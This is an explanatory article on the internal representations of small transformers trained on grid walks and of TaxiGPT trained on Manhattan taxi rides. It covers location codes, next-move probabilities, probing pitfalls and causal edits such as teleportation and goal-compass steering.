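Ordinary text can produce the same geometry. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) studies word embeddings, which learn one fixed vector per word from how often words occur near each other. It proves that if how often two place names occur near each other depends only on the distance between the places, the components are waves across the map and a linear probe can decode the coordinates. For the 48 contiguous US states, a model using only the distances between them predicted the leading components of both word embeddings and a large language model quite well. The map's open edges shift the waves' frequencies, so the waves don't exactly match the cosines above. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other symmetries and uses it to explain why language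 models represent celestial objects as points on a sphere.

A code in which neighbours are similar does contain location, so the map is not false. But it may have come from the statistics of the walks, without any computation of coordinates. The simplest version of this explanation is that the model mixes the vectors of neighbouring place names. The Foraging Model rules this out because every walk uses new names. Mixing them would produce vectors pointing in different directions each time, which could not line up into one grid over 1,000 walks. This argument does not apply to the direction tokens, which are the same in every walk.

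### What averaging over visits hides

Suppose the hidden state at a place token contained only a copy of the last move. It could then take only four values, so no single vector would identify a place. But averaging the hidden states over many visits would give each place a distinctive vector. For example, a walker can't enter the west column by moving east, so EAST would be missing from every average there.

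In a long random walk, each neighbour of a place is equally likely to have been the previous place, so the averages on a 3×3 grid can be calculated. If the horizontal axis is the share of arrivals by EAST minus the share by WEST, and the vertical axis is the share by NORTH minus the share by SOUTH, the corners lie at (±½, ±½), the middles of the sides lie ⅓ from the centre along one axis, and the central place lies at (0, 0). These points form a slightly pinched grid, and the first two principal components of the averages carry 92% of the variance between places.

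A probe on single visits gives a very different result. On a 4×4 grid, the last move alone predicts the coordinates with an R² of about 0.12. Baumgartner and colleagues measured 0.15 at layer 1, so the noisy position information they report in the early layers may reflect little more than recent moves. The score of 0.93 at layer 8 is far too high for recent moves to explain.

*Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar, 2026) gives an example of averages that look more orderly than the individual vectors. It examines how three language models represent ordered quantities, including bracket nesting depth. PCA on the average vector for each depth put more than 90% of the variance on one component. But a probe on individual tokens was only 53% to 57% accurate on new examples, compared with at least 99% on its training examples and 9% by chance. Bassi and Tomar note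 that the averages can form a clean line even when the tokens at each depth are widely scattered or fall into separate groups. In one model, the averages for depths 2 to 10 also pointed in nearly the same direction while depth 0 stood apart, so depth 0 alone may account for much of the apparent line.

Averaging can also hide changes during a walk. Early on, the model has not yet received enough input to determine where the edges are, so its vector for a place may differ from the one it produces after 100 steps. Plotting each visit separately, with early and late visits in different colours, would show whether the map is present throughout the walk or only in the average.

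### Comparing layers

PCA can also mislead about changes between layers. Researchers usually fit it to each layer separately, so the first component at layer 7 and the first component at layer 12 may be unrelated. An apparent change in what a layer represents can also be a change in the length of the vectors. In one language model studied in *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026), the first component at layer 12 accounted for 92% of the variance but was almost perfectly correlated with vector length. Its share fell to 26% after the vectors were scaled to equal length.

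Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026), in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, fit one PCA to the input embeddings and apply it to every later layer instead of refitting it each time. This would not suit the Foraging Model, whose embeddings of random names contain no location, so the fitted directions could miss a location code that forms later. They also compute all their numerical results in the full representation space, which is safer for comparing layers. For a walking model, one could compare the distance between two places with the same legal moves to the distance between two places with different legal moves at each layer.

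Plots that follow a single run from layer to layer, or from token to token, also need caution. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that PCA turns a long, high-dimensional random walk into smooth cosine curves. (The walk here is a series of random changes to a vector, not a route through a grid.) The kth component carries a share 6/(π²k²) of the variance, which is 61% for the first and 15% for the second. The residual stream is also a running sum, so a smooth path through the layers is weak evidence of an orderly computation.

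One remedy is to fit the components on one part of the data and apply them to another. In *High Dimensional Random Walks Can Appear Low Dimensional* (2017), components fitted to the first half of a random walk largely lost their dominance in the second half. Another remedy is to compare the data with a matched random walk, as *Progressive Cramming* (2026) does for the paths of optimised token embeddings. In models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, the matched random walk accounted for much of the apparent simplicity. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the real path spanned about 1.6 times as many dimensions as the matched random walk.

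### Tests that separate the explanations

A larger grid is the simplest way to tell a location code from an affordance code. On a 10×10 grid, legal moves alone can't give an R² above 0.49, so a score of 0.93 would be strong evidence of a location code. A stricter test trains and scores the probe only on inner places, which all have the same four legal moves, so an affordance code scores 0 on any grid. Pairs of places along the same side also work, since they share the same legal moves.

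Neither test excludes a code that gives every place its own unrelated direction. For that, researchers have to hold out whole places, not just some of the visits to them. If the vectors contained no noise, linear probes on a 10×10 grid would score as follows:

| What the layer represents | All places | Inner places only | Places held out one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal moves | 0.49 | 0 | about 0.49 |
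| A separate direction for each place | 1 | 1 | about 0 |
| Separate directions with neighbours mixed in | 1 | 1 | high |
| Coordinates | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When each place's vector includes parts of its neighbours' vectors, a probe does well on held-out places because it has already learned to decode those parts. It can therefore interpolate even if the layer has no separate axes for x and y.

An untrained network with the same architecture shows how much of a probe's score comes from the input format. With random weights, attention spreads fairly evenly over the earlier tokens, so its output is close to their average. If the input is a list of moves, this average contains the share of steps in each direction. For walks of equal length from the same starting place, the current coordinates are a linear function of those shares, so a probe could read them from an untrained network. The Manhattan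 taxi experiments include an untrained-network score. Pandey and colleagues also ran an untrained model, along with controls with shuffled category labels and shuffled layers, and their geometric effects disappeared. Baumgartner and colleagues report no untrained baseline for their probe.

Some of these tests would not require a new model, because the Foraging Model already handles 5×5 grids. On those grids, legal moves alone would score at most 0.80, and the nine inner places have identical legal moves. If a probe at layer 8 could locate those nine places, including ones held out of the probe's training, the layer would represent more about location than which moves are legal.

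## Walks with a known goal and deadline: why late layers turn towards the next move

The late clusters in Baumgartner and colleagues' Foraging Model could represent either the legal moves or the next-move distribution. Walks with a goal and a deadline separate the two. Brenner, Knösche and Scherf (2026), in *Grid-World Representations in Transformers Reflect Predictive Geometry*, trained small transformers on such walks and compared their hidden states with the exact next-move probabilities. The revised version, *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers*, finds that attention produces a code for location and time, which the MLP after it turns into a code for the next move.

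### Three kinds of walk

Each walker starts at the origin of an open grid and takes 20 steps. All complete routes to a given endpoint are equally likely. In the one-endpoint variant, the walker must finish at the origin. In the two-endpoint variant, it must finish at either (4, 0) or (−4, 0), and the input doesn't reveal which. The third variant adds obstacles that no route may enter.

The models' input is a string of at most eight moves from each walk, without place names. Brenner and colleagues trained 36 transformers, 12 for each variant, with one or two layers, one or two attention heads and three head sizes. All of them came within 0.014% of the lowest possible loss. This alone doesn't show that they add up moves, because each model could in principle have memorised the answers. There are at most 65,536 strings of eight moves, and each model trained on about 179 million samples.

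For one endpoint, the exact probabilities are easy to work out in the diagonal coordinates u = x + y and v = x − y. Every move changes both coordinates by 1:

| Move | Change in u | Change in v |
|---|---|---|
| right | +1 | +1 |
| up | +1 | −1 |
| down | −1 | +1 |
| left | −1 | −1 |

Each combination of signs corresponds to exactly one move, so u and v behave like two independent walks on a line, and both have to be at 0 when the steps run out. With r steps remaining, u has to fall (r + u)/2 times and rise (r − u)/2 times, in any order. The chance that it falls on the next step is therefore (r + u)/2r. Combining the two coordinates gives

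P(move) = ¼ × (1 − Δu × u/r) × (1 − Δv × v/r)

where Δu and Δv are the changes in the table.

A walker at (4, 0) after four steps has u and v both equal to 4 and 16 steps left, so each coordinate has to fall in 10 of them. A step left requires both to fall, which has a probability of 10/16 × 10/16 = 0.391. A step right requires both to rise, which has a probability of 0.141, and up and down have a probability of 0.234 each. A walker at (2, 0) after 12 steps has eight steps left, and each coordinate has to fall in five of them. Since 5/8 equals 10/16, this walker has the same four probabilities at a different place and time.

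The trained models were never given this pair, because step 12 is beyond their context of eight moves. In the one-endpoint walks they had to continue, a next-move distribution repeats only at the origin, where every move has probability ¼ at steps 2, 4 and 6.

### What the whole future needs and what the next move needs

A sufficient statistic is a summary of the past that allows the same predictions as the complete past. For sequence models, *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) states the condition as

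E[f(future) | summary] = E[f(future) | all tokens so far]

for every bounded function f of the future tokens. The paper calls a summary that meets this condition a belief state.

For all three kinds of walk, location and time together are enough to determine the probabilities of the walker's future moves. The number of ways to complete a route depends on where the walker is and how many steps remain, but not on the order of its earlier moves. For example, RIGHT UP and UP RIGHT leave the same ways to finish. Location and time are also enough when the endpoint is unknown, because they determine how probable each endpoint is. For a walker at (2, 0) after six steps, the path counts make (4, 0) nine times as likely as (−4, 0).

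The next move requires less information. Four probabilities that add up to 1 have only three free values, which Brenner and colleagues write as an effective field q with components q_u, q_v and q_uv:

P(move) ∝ exp(−q_u Δu − q_v Δv − q_uv Δu Δv)

With one endpoint and no obstacles, q_u is artanh(u/r), q_v is artanh(v/r) and q_uv is 0, where artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent. Both worked states have q_u = q_v = 0.255. With two endpoints, the next-move distribution is a mixture of the two single-endpoint distributions, and q_uv is generally nonzero.

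The effective field therefore gives the next move exactly, but it can discard information about later moves. If both walkers in the example step left, the one who started at (4, 0) has a 36% chance of going left again, and the other has a 33% chance. The first version of the paper combined location and remaining time into a single vector and wrongly described that vector as sufficient for any future prediction. The example's two starting states have the same q, which is the vector's exact counterpart, but different futures. In the revision, location and remaining time together are sufficient to predict the whole future, and q is sufficient only for the next move.

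### After attention: location and time

The way the first attention part builds the location code is unusually simple. In a one-layer, one-head model that Brenner and colleagues analysed in detail, attention puts nearly equal weight on all the moves so far, so it averages what they contribute. Each move contributes a vector for its direction plus a vector for its sequence position, with almost no interaction between them. The direction vectors for left and right lie at opposite ends of one axis, and those for up and down at opposite ends of another. The average is then approximately

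attention output ≈ constant + A(x/t, y/t) + time code

where t is the number of moves so far and A is a fixed matrix. After RIGHT RIGHT UP RIGHT, for example, the average displacement is (¾, ¼). With t = 4, this determines the location, (3, 1). Because every token is a move, t is simply the last token's sequence position, which the positional encoding supplies. The same pattern appeared in the models for all three kinds of walk.

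An untrained transformer would also average its inputs fairly evenly, so the architecture alone provides part of this code. But in a network with random direction vectors, RIGHT LEFT and UP DOWN would have different averages, although both walks return to the start. Training arranges the vectors so that opposite moves cancel and the two walks have the same average. This mainly removes information about how many steps were horizontal and how many were vertical, which does not affect the rest of the walk once the location is known.

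Brenner and colleagues decoded location and time from the hidden state, and also used an encoding probe to measure how well location and time predict the hidden state. After attention, a linear formula using only x/t, y/t and log t explained 86% to 99% of the hidden state's variance. Because the vectors have at least 32 dimensions, this is a much stronger result than a good decoding score.

The encoding probes, however, used hidden states averaged over all the walks that reached the same place at the same time. A layer that only copied the last move could also score well on these averages, because on a grid without obstacles the last move, averaged over all equally likely routes to (x, y) in t steps, is exactly (x/t, y/t). The uniform attention weights and the cancelling direction vectors are better evidence, because they show how the network accumulates the moves of a single walk.

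The code is also largely the same across the three kinds of walk. Brenner and colleagues compared networks using linear centred kernel alignment, which is 1 if two networks arrange the same states identically up to rotation and scale. After attention, well-trained networks from different variants scored 0.95 to 0.97, about as high as networks trained on the same variant. The least similar models, one-layer networks trained with obstacles, still scored above 0.72. The walks lead to different endpoints, but they share a grid and four moves, and averaging those moves works for all of them.

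The obstacle variant best tests whether this code contains more than the network needs to predict the next move. The walker has the same next-move distribution at (−2, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 0), but a different future from each. A network that kept only what it needed for the next prediction could give all three places the same vector. After attention, the location-and-time numbers, which differ between the three places, still explained the hidden states well.

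### After the MLP: the next move

The MLP changes the code differently for each kind of walk. After the MLP and the final normalisation, a linear probe can decode the effective field almost perfectly. The similarity between variants drops at the same time, for example from 0.82 to 0.43 between the one-endpoint networks and the one-layer obstacle networks.

Brenner and colleagues also fitted a linear relation between the averaged hidden states and the location-and-time numbers, and tested it on combinations of place and time that they had left out of the fit. The table gives the range of R² over the 12 networks for each kind of walk:

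| Variant | After attention | After the MLP |
|---|---|---|
| One endpoint | 0.93–0.99 | 0.71–0.86 |
| Two endpoints | 0.96–0.99 | 0.64–0.81 |
| Obstacles | 0.84–0.97 | 0.08–0.75 |

The network may still encode the location despite a low score after the MLP. The paper is unclear about whether this fit predicts the coordinates from the hidden states or the reverse. If it predicts the hidden states from the coordinates, a low score only means that other signals make up much of the activity.

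The late code can also be a nonlinear function of the earlier one. With one endpoint, the next-move probability q depends nonlinearly on location and time, and no two states in the training range share a value of q except those at the origin. The hidden states now line up with the probabilities instead of location, but an observer who knew the formula for q could still work out where the walker is. With obstacles, three places lead to the same q, so the conversion can permanently erase the difference between them.

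At the logits, at least 91% of the signal's variance lies in two dimensions. The formula predicts this for one endpoint, because q_uv is then 0 and only two numbers vary.

### Recurrent networks do as well without the separate stage

A recurrent network reads one token at a time and carries a hidden state from each step to the next. Brenner and colleagues trained 60 of them on the same walks, using the two most common designs, LSTM and GRU. Those with 256 hidden units came within about 0.013% of the lowest possible loss, much like the transformers. The smallest, with 16 units, were up to 0.25% above it on the obstacle walks.

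Linear probes could decode location, time and the effective field from the recurrent networks' hidden states. But location and time accounted for only 48% to 79% of the variance of these states, compared with 86% to 99% in the transformers after attention. The effective field accounted for 91% of the variance in the top layer with one endpoint, 43% with two and 13% with obstacles. The recurrent networks thus hold the same information as the transformers, but they mix it with other signals, and location and time don't account for nearly all of the variance at any stage.

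This difference probably comes from what each network has to store. A recurrent network's hidden state is its only memory, so it must contain what the network needs for later predictions as well as the next one. A transformer can attend to earlier tokens, but in a one-layer transformer, later tokens attend only to the initial vectors of earlier ones, before any attention or MLP output has been added. The location computed at one step is therefore used only for the next prediction, and at the following step the network computes location again from the list of moves.

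The one-layer obstacle networks therefore gain nothing later from separating the three places that have the same predictions. The extra detail is a by-product of averaging the moves. Brenner and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They attribute the separate location stage to the architecture, since attention can work out location with little computation, whether or not the next prediction needs all of it.

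This comparison is somewhat uneven, however. In the transformers, the clean location code appears halfway through a layer, between attention and the MLP. The recurrent networks were examined only at the end of each step, but an LSTM or GRU also computes intermediate values within a step, and a separate location stage could exist there.

### Why predictions shape the last layer

The late turn towards the next move follows from how a transformer produces its output. Leaving out the final normalisation, the logit for a move a is w_a · h, where h is the last hidden state and w_a is that move's row of the output matrix. Suppose two states, with hidden states h₁ and h₂, require the same next-move distribution. Their logits can differ only by a constant that is the same for all moves, so for every pair of moves a and b

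(w_a − w_b) · (h₁ − h₂) = 0

With four moves, this amounts to three independent conditions. In the directions that affect the prediction, the two hidden states have to agree.

States that require the same prediction can still differ in the directions that do not affect the output, and a vector of width 64 has 61 of these. The output layer therefore does not force the network to erase location, and a probe might still find it there. But once later tokens no longer use these differences, keeping them does not reduce the next-move loss. The final normalisation may also discourage them, because it rescales the whole vector, so a large component that does not affect the output shrinks the part that sets the logits. As a result, states that require the same prediction tend to converge near the output.

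Theory and experiments outside navigation support this tendency. In *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024) analysed an idealised model whose hidden states can take any value. They found that contexts followed by the same set of next tokens collapse together when projected onto a suitable subspace. As in the calculation above, the collapse need not extend to every direction.

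Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, tracked the convergence during training. Each input to their transformers combined, for example, an arbitrary number, "dark red" and "small circle", and the correct answer was "red circle". Early in training, the last layer gave similar vectors to inputs that shared a colour or a shape. With much longer training, it moved towards an arrangement that depended only on the answer, especially in the larger models. How strongly a last layer groups its inputs by prediction may therefore depend on how long the model has trained.

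Across the layers of these models, the grouping by answer was generally strongest near the output. In two of the three experiments, though, the upper layers often held the shared features as well as the answers.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) reports the clearest case of a distinction that disappears before the output. One data source repeats a pattern of two random bits followed by a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. A reader who doesn't know where the pattern begins can be in any of 36 belief states, many of which lead to the same next-token prediction. The last layer represented these states poorly, but the hidden states of all layers combined represented them well. Distances between the combined vectors matched distances between the belief states with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances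 between next-token predictions. For another data source, whose belief states and predictions have nearly the same arrangement, the belief states remained readable up to the last layer.

### What this means for clusters of legal moves

In a uniform random walk, places with the same legal moves require the same prediction. The clusters at layer 12 of the Foraging Model therefore follow from the output argument, whether or not the model represents legality itself.

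The late layers of the grid walkers seem to encode how probable each next move is, rather than only which moves are possible. On an open grid, every move is possible at most places and times, so a code for possible moves alone would give most states the same vector. The late hidden states instead vary gradually with the probabilities. The Manhattan taxi model also groups intersections by legal moves, but its routes have destinations, so legality and probability can be separated there.

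A small change to the Foraging data would test this. If walkers in two of the central places preferred north and those in the other two preferred east, all four places would still have the same legal moves. The central cluster should then split in two if the output argument is right, but stay whole if the layer encodes only which moves are legal.

Fine-tuning experiments give some evidence that training on prediction makes models treat places with the same legal moves as more alike. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained five kinds of network on random walks along a line of up to five positions, where each step was left, right or stay. They then gave each position an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned the network on 100 examples. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels and scored how well the network kept different positions apart when it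 extended the labels to new walks, with higher scores meaning clearer separation. On the five-position line, the transformer scored 0.626 for pairs with the same legal moves and 0.710 for pairs with different ones. The other four kinds of network, including recurrent ones, also scored lower for pairs with the same legal moves.

On a line, however, places with the same legal moves are also close together. The three inner positions are 1.3 steps apart on average, compared with 2.3 for pairs with different legal moves. A location code that gives neighbouring places similar vectors could therefore produce the same gap. Vafa and colleagues found a larger gap in the board game Othello, where the transformer scored 0.458 and 0.625. That result does not depend on distance along a line, but boards with the same legal moves may resemble each other in other ways.

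### Why there is a location stage at all

The output argument explains where a code for the next move should appear, but not what comes before it. To compute the probabilities, a network has to combine the moves somehow, and location is a convenient intermediate result. But the recurrent networks predict well without a stage that encodes location alone.

A different explanation is that the network needs to predict later tokens. Two states may require the same prediction now but different ones after a few more moves, so a network that erased the difference immediately would make mistakes later. Shai and colleagues note that this reasoning holds for recurrent networks, whose hidden state has to carry everything forward. For transformers, they only hypothesize that the information must be present somewhere across the layers at each token. A one-layer transformer doesn't need to keep the information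 at each token, because later tokens can recover it from the original moves.

The architecture probably explains more in such small networks. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, likewise find that transformers update beliefs in parallel and only partially, within the limits of their architecture. For the grid walkers, averaging the moves in parallel happens to give the exact location. It would not in a world where the same move can have different effects in different places, such as a maze where a walker who hits a wall stays put.

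It is also unclear how far the two stages apply to deep models. The grid-walker transformers have at most two layers and read eight moves from a fixed start, and Brenner and colleagues did not test them on walks outside the training distribution. In the 12-layer Foraging Model, the location probe peaks at layer 8, not right after the first attention part. This model must also infer the edges of its grid and learn new place names in every walk, which a simple average of the moves cannot do.

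In a deep transformer, a location code in the middle layers can help with more than the next prediction, because later tokens can attend to the hidden states of earlier tokens at the input to every layer. They cannot attend to the output of the last layer. This would be consistent with a regrouping as late as layers 11 and 12. To test this explanation, researchers could remove the location code from earlier place tokens at one layer after another and find the depth at which removing it no longer makes later predictions worse.

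## A model trained on taxi rides through Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a 48-layer model on taxi rides among 4,580 intersections in Manhattan. By comparison, the grid walkers have one or two layers, and the Foraging Model has to keep track of only 16 places. Vafa, Chen and colleagues concluded from the taxi model's mistakes that its map of the city was incoherent. Beckmann and colleagues, who call the model TaxiGPT, later examined its hidden states and found an accurate map. They trace the mistakes to moments when the model confuses one intersection with another.

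The city is the same in every ride, so TaxiGPT, unlike the Foraging Model, can store the map in its weights.

### Legal turns and an impossible map

Vafa and colleagues took pickup and dropoff points from public taxi records and generated routes between them on a graph of Manhattan's streets. Each input gives the origin and destination, then a series of moves, each in one of eight compass directions, and then a token marking the end of the ride. They trained one model on shortest paths and a second on noisy shortest paths, computed after randomly changing the street lengths. They trained the third, TaxiGPT, on random walks that end at the destination.

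All three models chose a legal next turn almost every time. The graph has 9,846 street links, or about 2.1 exits per intersection, so a direction picked at random would be legal only 27% of the time. Still, Vafa and colleagues argue that a high share of legal moves is weak evidence that a model has learned a map. They imagine a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks columns at random would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

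Two tests therefore used longer continuations. If two routes end at the same intersection and have the same destination, the model should accept the same continuations after both. TaxiGPT passed this compression test about half the time, and the two shortest-path models passed 10% and 5% of the time. The second test checked whether the model accepts different continuations from different places. TaxiGPT scored almost perfectly, while the other two missed most of the differences.

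Vafa and colleagues also rebuilt a map from TaxiGPT's rides between 6,400 pairs of intersections. Their algorithm kept the true intersections and added a false street only when it could not otherwise explain a ride. The resulting map had streets that pointed in impossible directions and passed over other streets. As a control, they put random errors into correct rides at TaxiGPT's error rate. The map rebuilt from those rides looked much closer to the real one. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024) described TaxiGPT as giving near-perfect driving directions without an accurate internal map.

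However, the control covers only one kind of error, in which a single move is mislabeled and the rest of the ride still follows the true route. A model that mistakes one intersection for another may make several moves in a row that fit the wrong place, and the algorithm may then have to add several false streets to account for them. A model with an accurate map could therefore produce an incoherent reconstruction if it sometimes loses track of the taxi.

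### What the layers hold

To find out whether TaxiGPT has such a map, Beckmann and colleagues averaged its hidden states over many visits to each intersection and subtracted the overall average. This gave one vector per intersection at each layer. To decode the taxi's location during a new ride, they looked for the intersection whose average was closest to the current hidden state.

| Layer | What the test finds | Result |
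|---|---|---|
| 6 | Latitude and longitude, from the intersection vectors | R² of 0.988 for both |
| 11 | Editing the location changes the next move | 93% of 200 scenes |
| 15 | The intersection each legal move leads to | 89.2% correct |
| 16 | The direction of the destination | median error of 18.1° |
| 18 | The current intersection | 99.7% correct |
| 18 | Legal moves, by linear probe | F1 of 0.989 |
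| 31 | The complete set of legal moves, by logit lens | 99.4% of intersections |

(F1 combines missed legal moves and false alarms into one score, with 1 for perfect.)

The coordinate test is strict because the probe had to locate intersections left out of its training. But the same test on an untrained network gave an R² of 0.534 for latitude and 0.474 for longitude, probably in large part because the hidden states were averaged at each intersection. Rides tend to pass through places near their origin and destination, so the average hidden state at an intersection contains traces of the names of nearby places, even in a network with random weights. Training raises both scores a great deal, but Beckmann and colleagues did not test whether TaxiGPT uses the coordinates.

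The model works out its location and the legal moves in overlapping layers, although the table might suggest that the legal moves come much later. At layer 18, where the current intersection is easiest to decode, a linear probe can already read the legal moves almost perfectly. The logit lens has an F1 of 0.937 at that layer and 0.993 by layer 24. The peak at layer 31 therefore marks where the legal moves are best aligned with the output, as expected near the end of the network, rather than where the model works them out. The location of the peak also depends on the cutoff. Beckmann and colleagues counted a move as legal if its probability exceeded 1%, but with a cutoff of 3% the best layer is 35.

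The intersection vectors at layer 18 cluster by legal moves. Manhattan's intersections have 104 different sets of legal moves, and 91.4% of the vectors are closer to the average vector for their own set than to the average for any other. Beckmann and colleagues call this affordance packing. They also sorted the vectors into 104 clusters and compared these with the sets of legal moves and with 104 geographic clusters. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the vector clusters scored 0.574 against legal moves and 0.192 against geography.

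This comparison somewhat understates how much the vectors reflect geography, because a city has no natural boundaries between clusters, while sets of legal moves are distinct categories. Among intersections with the same legal moves, those closer together on the map have more similar vectors, with an average cosine similarity of 0.290 for the closest fifth of pairs and 0.213 for the farthest fifth.

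The average cosine within a group also gives a rough idea of how much of each vector represents legal moves. Suppose each vector, scaled to length 1, is the sum of a part a that its group shares and a part b of its own, with all these parts at right angles to each other. For two intersections i and j in the same group,

cos(i, j) = (a + bᵢ) · (a + bⱼ) = |a|²

The measured average is 0.234, so the shared part would make up about a quarter of the squared length, and the rest would distinguish the intersections within a group. So the same vector represents both location and affordance.

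After layer 18, the closest-average method becomes less accurate, but a trained linear probe can still recover the current intersection, so the location code persists while other signals change the overall vector. In TaxiGPT, the codes for location and legal moves coexist from layer 18 at the latest, whereas the Foraging Model's PCA plots seem to show weak location information first, then a grid, then clusters of legal moves.

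### Moving the taxi inside the model

The teleportation test shows that TaxiGPT uses its location code. Beckmann and colleagues chose two intersections, X and T, that are both one move from the destination but require different moves to reach it. They let the taxi drive to X and then edited the hidden state at layer 11:

h′ = h + 1.5u_T − 1.5u_X

where u_T and u_X are the vectors of the two intersections. The edit succeeds if the model's next move is the one that leads from T to the destination.

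The edit succeeded in 93% of 200 scenes, compared with 8% when it used the vectors of random intersections and 0% when no edit was made. Across 24,877 scenes, the edit worked more than half the time for 94% of the 4,202 intersections that could be tested. The probability of the correct move rose from 10% to 57% on average.

The vectors also encode legal moves, so the edit changes these as well as the location. The model could then favour the correct move simply because it is legal at T. But with about two exits per intersection, legality alone would identify the correct move only about half the time, so the model very probably combines the new location with the destination.

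The directions found by linear probes worked less well, succeeding in at most 59% of scenes. The edit works best at layer 11, although the current intersection is easiest to decode at layer 18. The best layers for editing and decoding can differ because an edit has to come early enough for later layers to act on it.

A map also has to represent how places connect. Beckmann and colleagues trained one linear probe for each of the eight moves to predict the next intersection's vector from the current hidden state. At layer 15, these probes identified the correct next intersection in 89.2% of cases, even though they had not been trained on rides through the starting intersection. With shuffled targets, the score was 0.03%.

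In a second test, they inserted the vector of an intersection, gave the model a move, and checked which other intersection's vector grew most. It was the correct next intersection for 76.6% of 8,934 streets. TaxiGPT therefore represents where moves lead, which Pezzulo and colleagues count as part of a cognitive map.

### How the model keeps track of location

TaxiGPT could compute its location from the origin and the full list of moves, or start from a location it had already computed at an earlier token. To find out which, Beckmann and colleagues removed the location code from earlier tokens and decoded the current intersection at the last token. They left the origin, the destination and the last token intact.

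| What remains at earlier tokens | Current intersection decoded |
|---|---|
| Everything | 99.8% |
| Location at the last 20 moves only | 99.2% |
| Location at the last six moves only | 91.7% |
| Location at the latest earlier move only | 60.0% |
| No location | 14.8% |
| Location, but not the directions of the moves | 99.0% |

These scores come from rides of 27 to 34 moves. Removing a random part of the hidden states with as many dimensions as the location code left the score at 99.8%. The model therefore mainly uses recent locations within a look-back window to determine its current location, rather than the list of moves. On rides of two to four moves, its location could still be recovered 69.2% of the time without earlier locations, presumably because so few moves are easy to add up.

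The one-layer grid walkers cannot reuse earlier locations like this, but in a deep transformer such as TaxiGPT, a location code in the middle layers helps the model process later tokens.

The look-back window can't be the whole mechanism, though. A token can only read the lower-layer states of earlier tokens, so passing location along one move at a time would take one layer per move. Rides can have up to 99 moves, and the location is already clear at layer 18, so the model must combine several moves at once somewhere. The ablation doesn't show how, because it only changed what the last token could read from earlier tokens and left the computation at those tokens unchanged.

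### The goal compass

Choosing between legal moves requires a sense of where the destination lies. Beckmann and colleagues sorted hidden states into 16 groups by the direction from the taxi to its destination and computed each group's average, μ_b. They first centred the states within each intersection so that location would interfere less. The averages define two axes:

v_cos = Σ cos(θ_b) μ_b and v_sin = Σ sin(θ_b) μ_b

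where θ_b is the direction of group b. The angle of a hidden state in the plane of these axes gives the direction of the destination. At layer 16 its median error is 18.1°, compared with 90° for guessing. Beckmann and colleagues call this action-related code the goal compass.

Setting the compass to a chosen direction made the taxi travel that way. After 12 moves, the taxi's overall direction was off by a median of 18.1°, the same as the decoding error. Removing the compass at layer 18 separated navigation from legality:

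| Moves to the destination | 3–6 | 7–11 | 12–17 | 18–32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destination reached, with compass | 100% | 100% | 99% | 94% |
| Destination reached, without compass | 68% | 54% | 38% | 23% |
| Legal moves without compass | 99.5% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 99.5% |

Removing a random plane had almost no effect. A taxi wandering without the compass will reach a nearby destination by chance more often than a distant one, which may explain part of the decline with distance.

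The two codes also affect different parts of the output. The intersection vectors give legal moves a logit of about +12 and illegal moves about −4. Among legal moves, the difference between moves towards the destination and moves away from it is only 0.11 for the intersection vectors, compared with 1.94 for compass edits. TaxiGPT thus represents legal moves and the direction of the destination separately, then combines them into the next-move distribution.

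The order in which the compass and the current intersection become easiest to decode varies between models. In TaxiGPT, the compass is decoded best two layers earlier than the current intersection, but in all four of the other taxi models that Beckmann and colleagues measured, the compass peaked later. Gaps of a few layers are weak evidence of what the model computes first, especially since the teleportation edit already works at layer 11.

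Another direction at layer 16 controls how much the taxi wanders. TaxiGPT learned from random walks, and its routes are on average 3.72 times as long as the shortest path. Steering along this direction reduced the average to 1.26 times, but the share of rides that ended at the destination also fell, from 94.7% to 88.6%. The long detours therefore partly imitate the training data and are not evidence that the model lacks a map.

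### How overlapping vectors lead to illegal moves

TaxiGPT stores locations in superposition, which means it represents more intersections than it has dimensions, so their vectors overlap. Its hidden states have 1,600 dimensions, of which 244 account for 90% of the variance between 4,516 intersection vectors. The cosine between an intersection's vector and its nearest neighbour averages 0.668, so a signal of strength 1 for one intersection also registers, on average, as 0.668 for the other.

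Noise can then make the wrong intersection appear more active than the right one. If the true signal has strength s and the two vectors have a cosine of c, the true intersection leads by

s − cs = (1 − c)s

With a strength of 360 and a cosine of 0.65, the lead is only 126, compared with 331 for an almost unrelated vector with a cosine of 0.08. Mild noise therefore mostly causes confusion between intersections with similar vectors. Because of affordance packing, these intersections tend to have the same legal moves, so a move chosen for the wrong intersection is usually legal at the actual one.

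Beckmann and colleagues found this pattern in what they call the stress test, rides of the kind used to rebuild the map. The table gives medians at layer 18:

| Type of error | Strength of true location | Cosine of wrong and true location | Shared legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion without an illegal move | 360 | 0.65 | 100% |
| Confusion with an illegal move | 244 | 0.38 | 33% |
| Severely corrupted location | 171 | 0.08 | 0% |

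The second kind accounts for 25% of illegal moves and the third for 29%. In another 24%, the right intersection was the most active, but other active intersections promoted an illegal move. Another 16% occurred when a signal to stop was active late in a ride, along with unusually strong noise. Most of the rest were moves that happened to be sampled even though the model gave them almost no probability.

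TaxiGPT often recovers from harmless confusions because the look-back window still contains the right location from earlier moves. It recovered from 67.8% of all confusions in the stress test within five moves.

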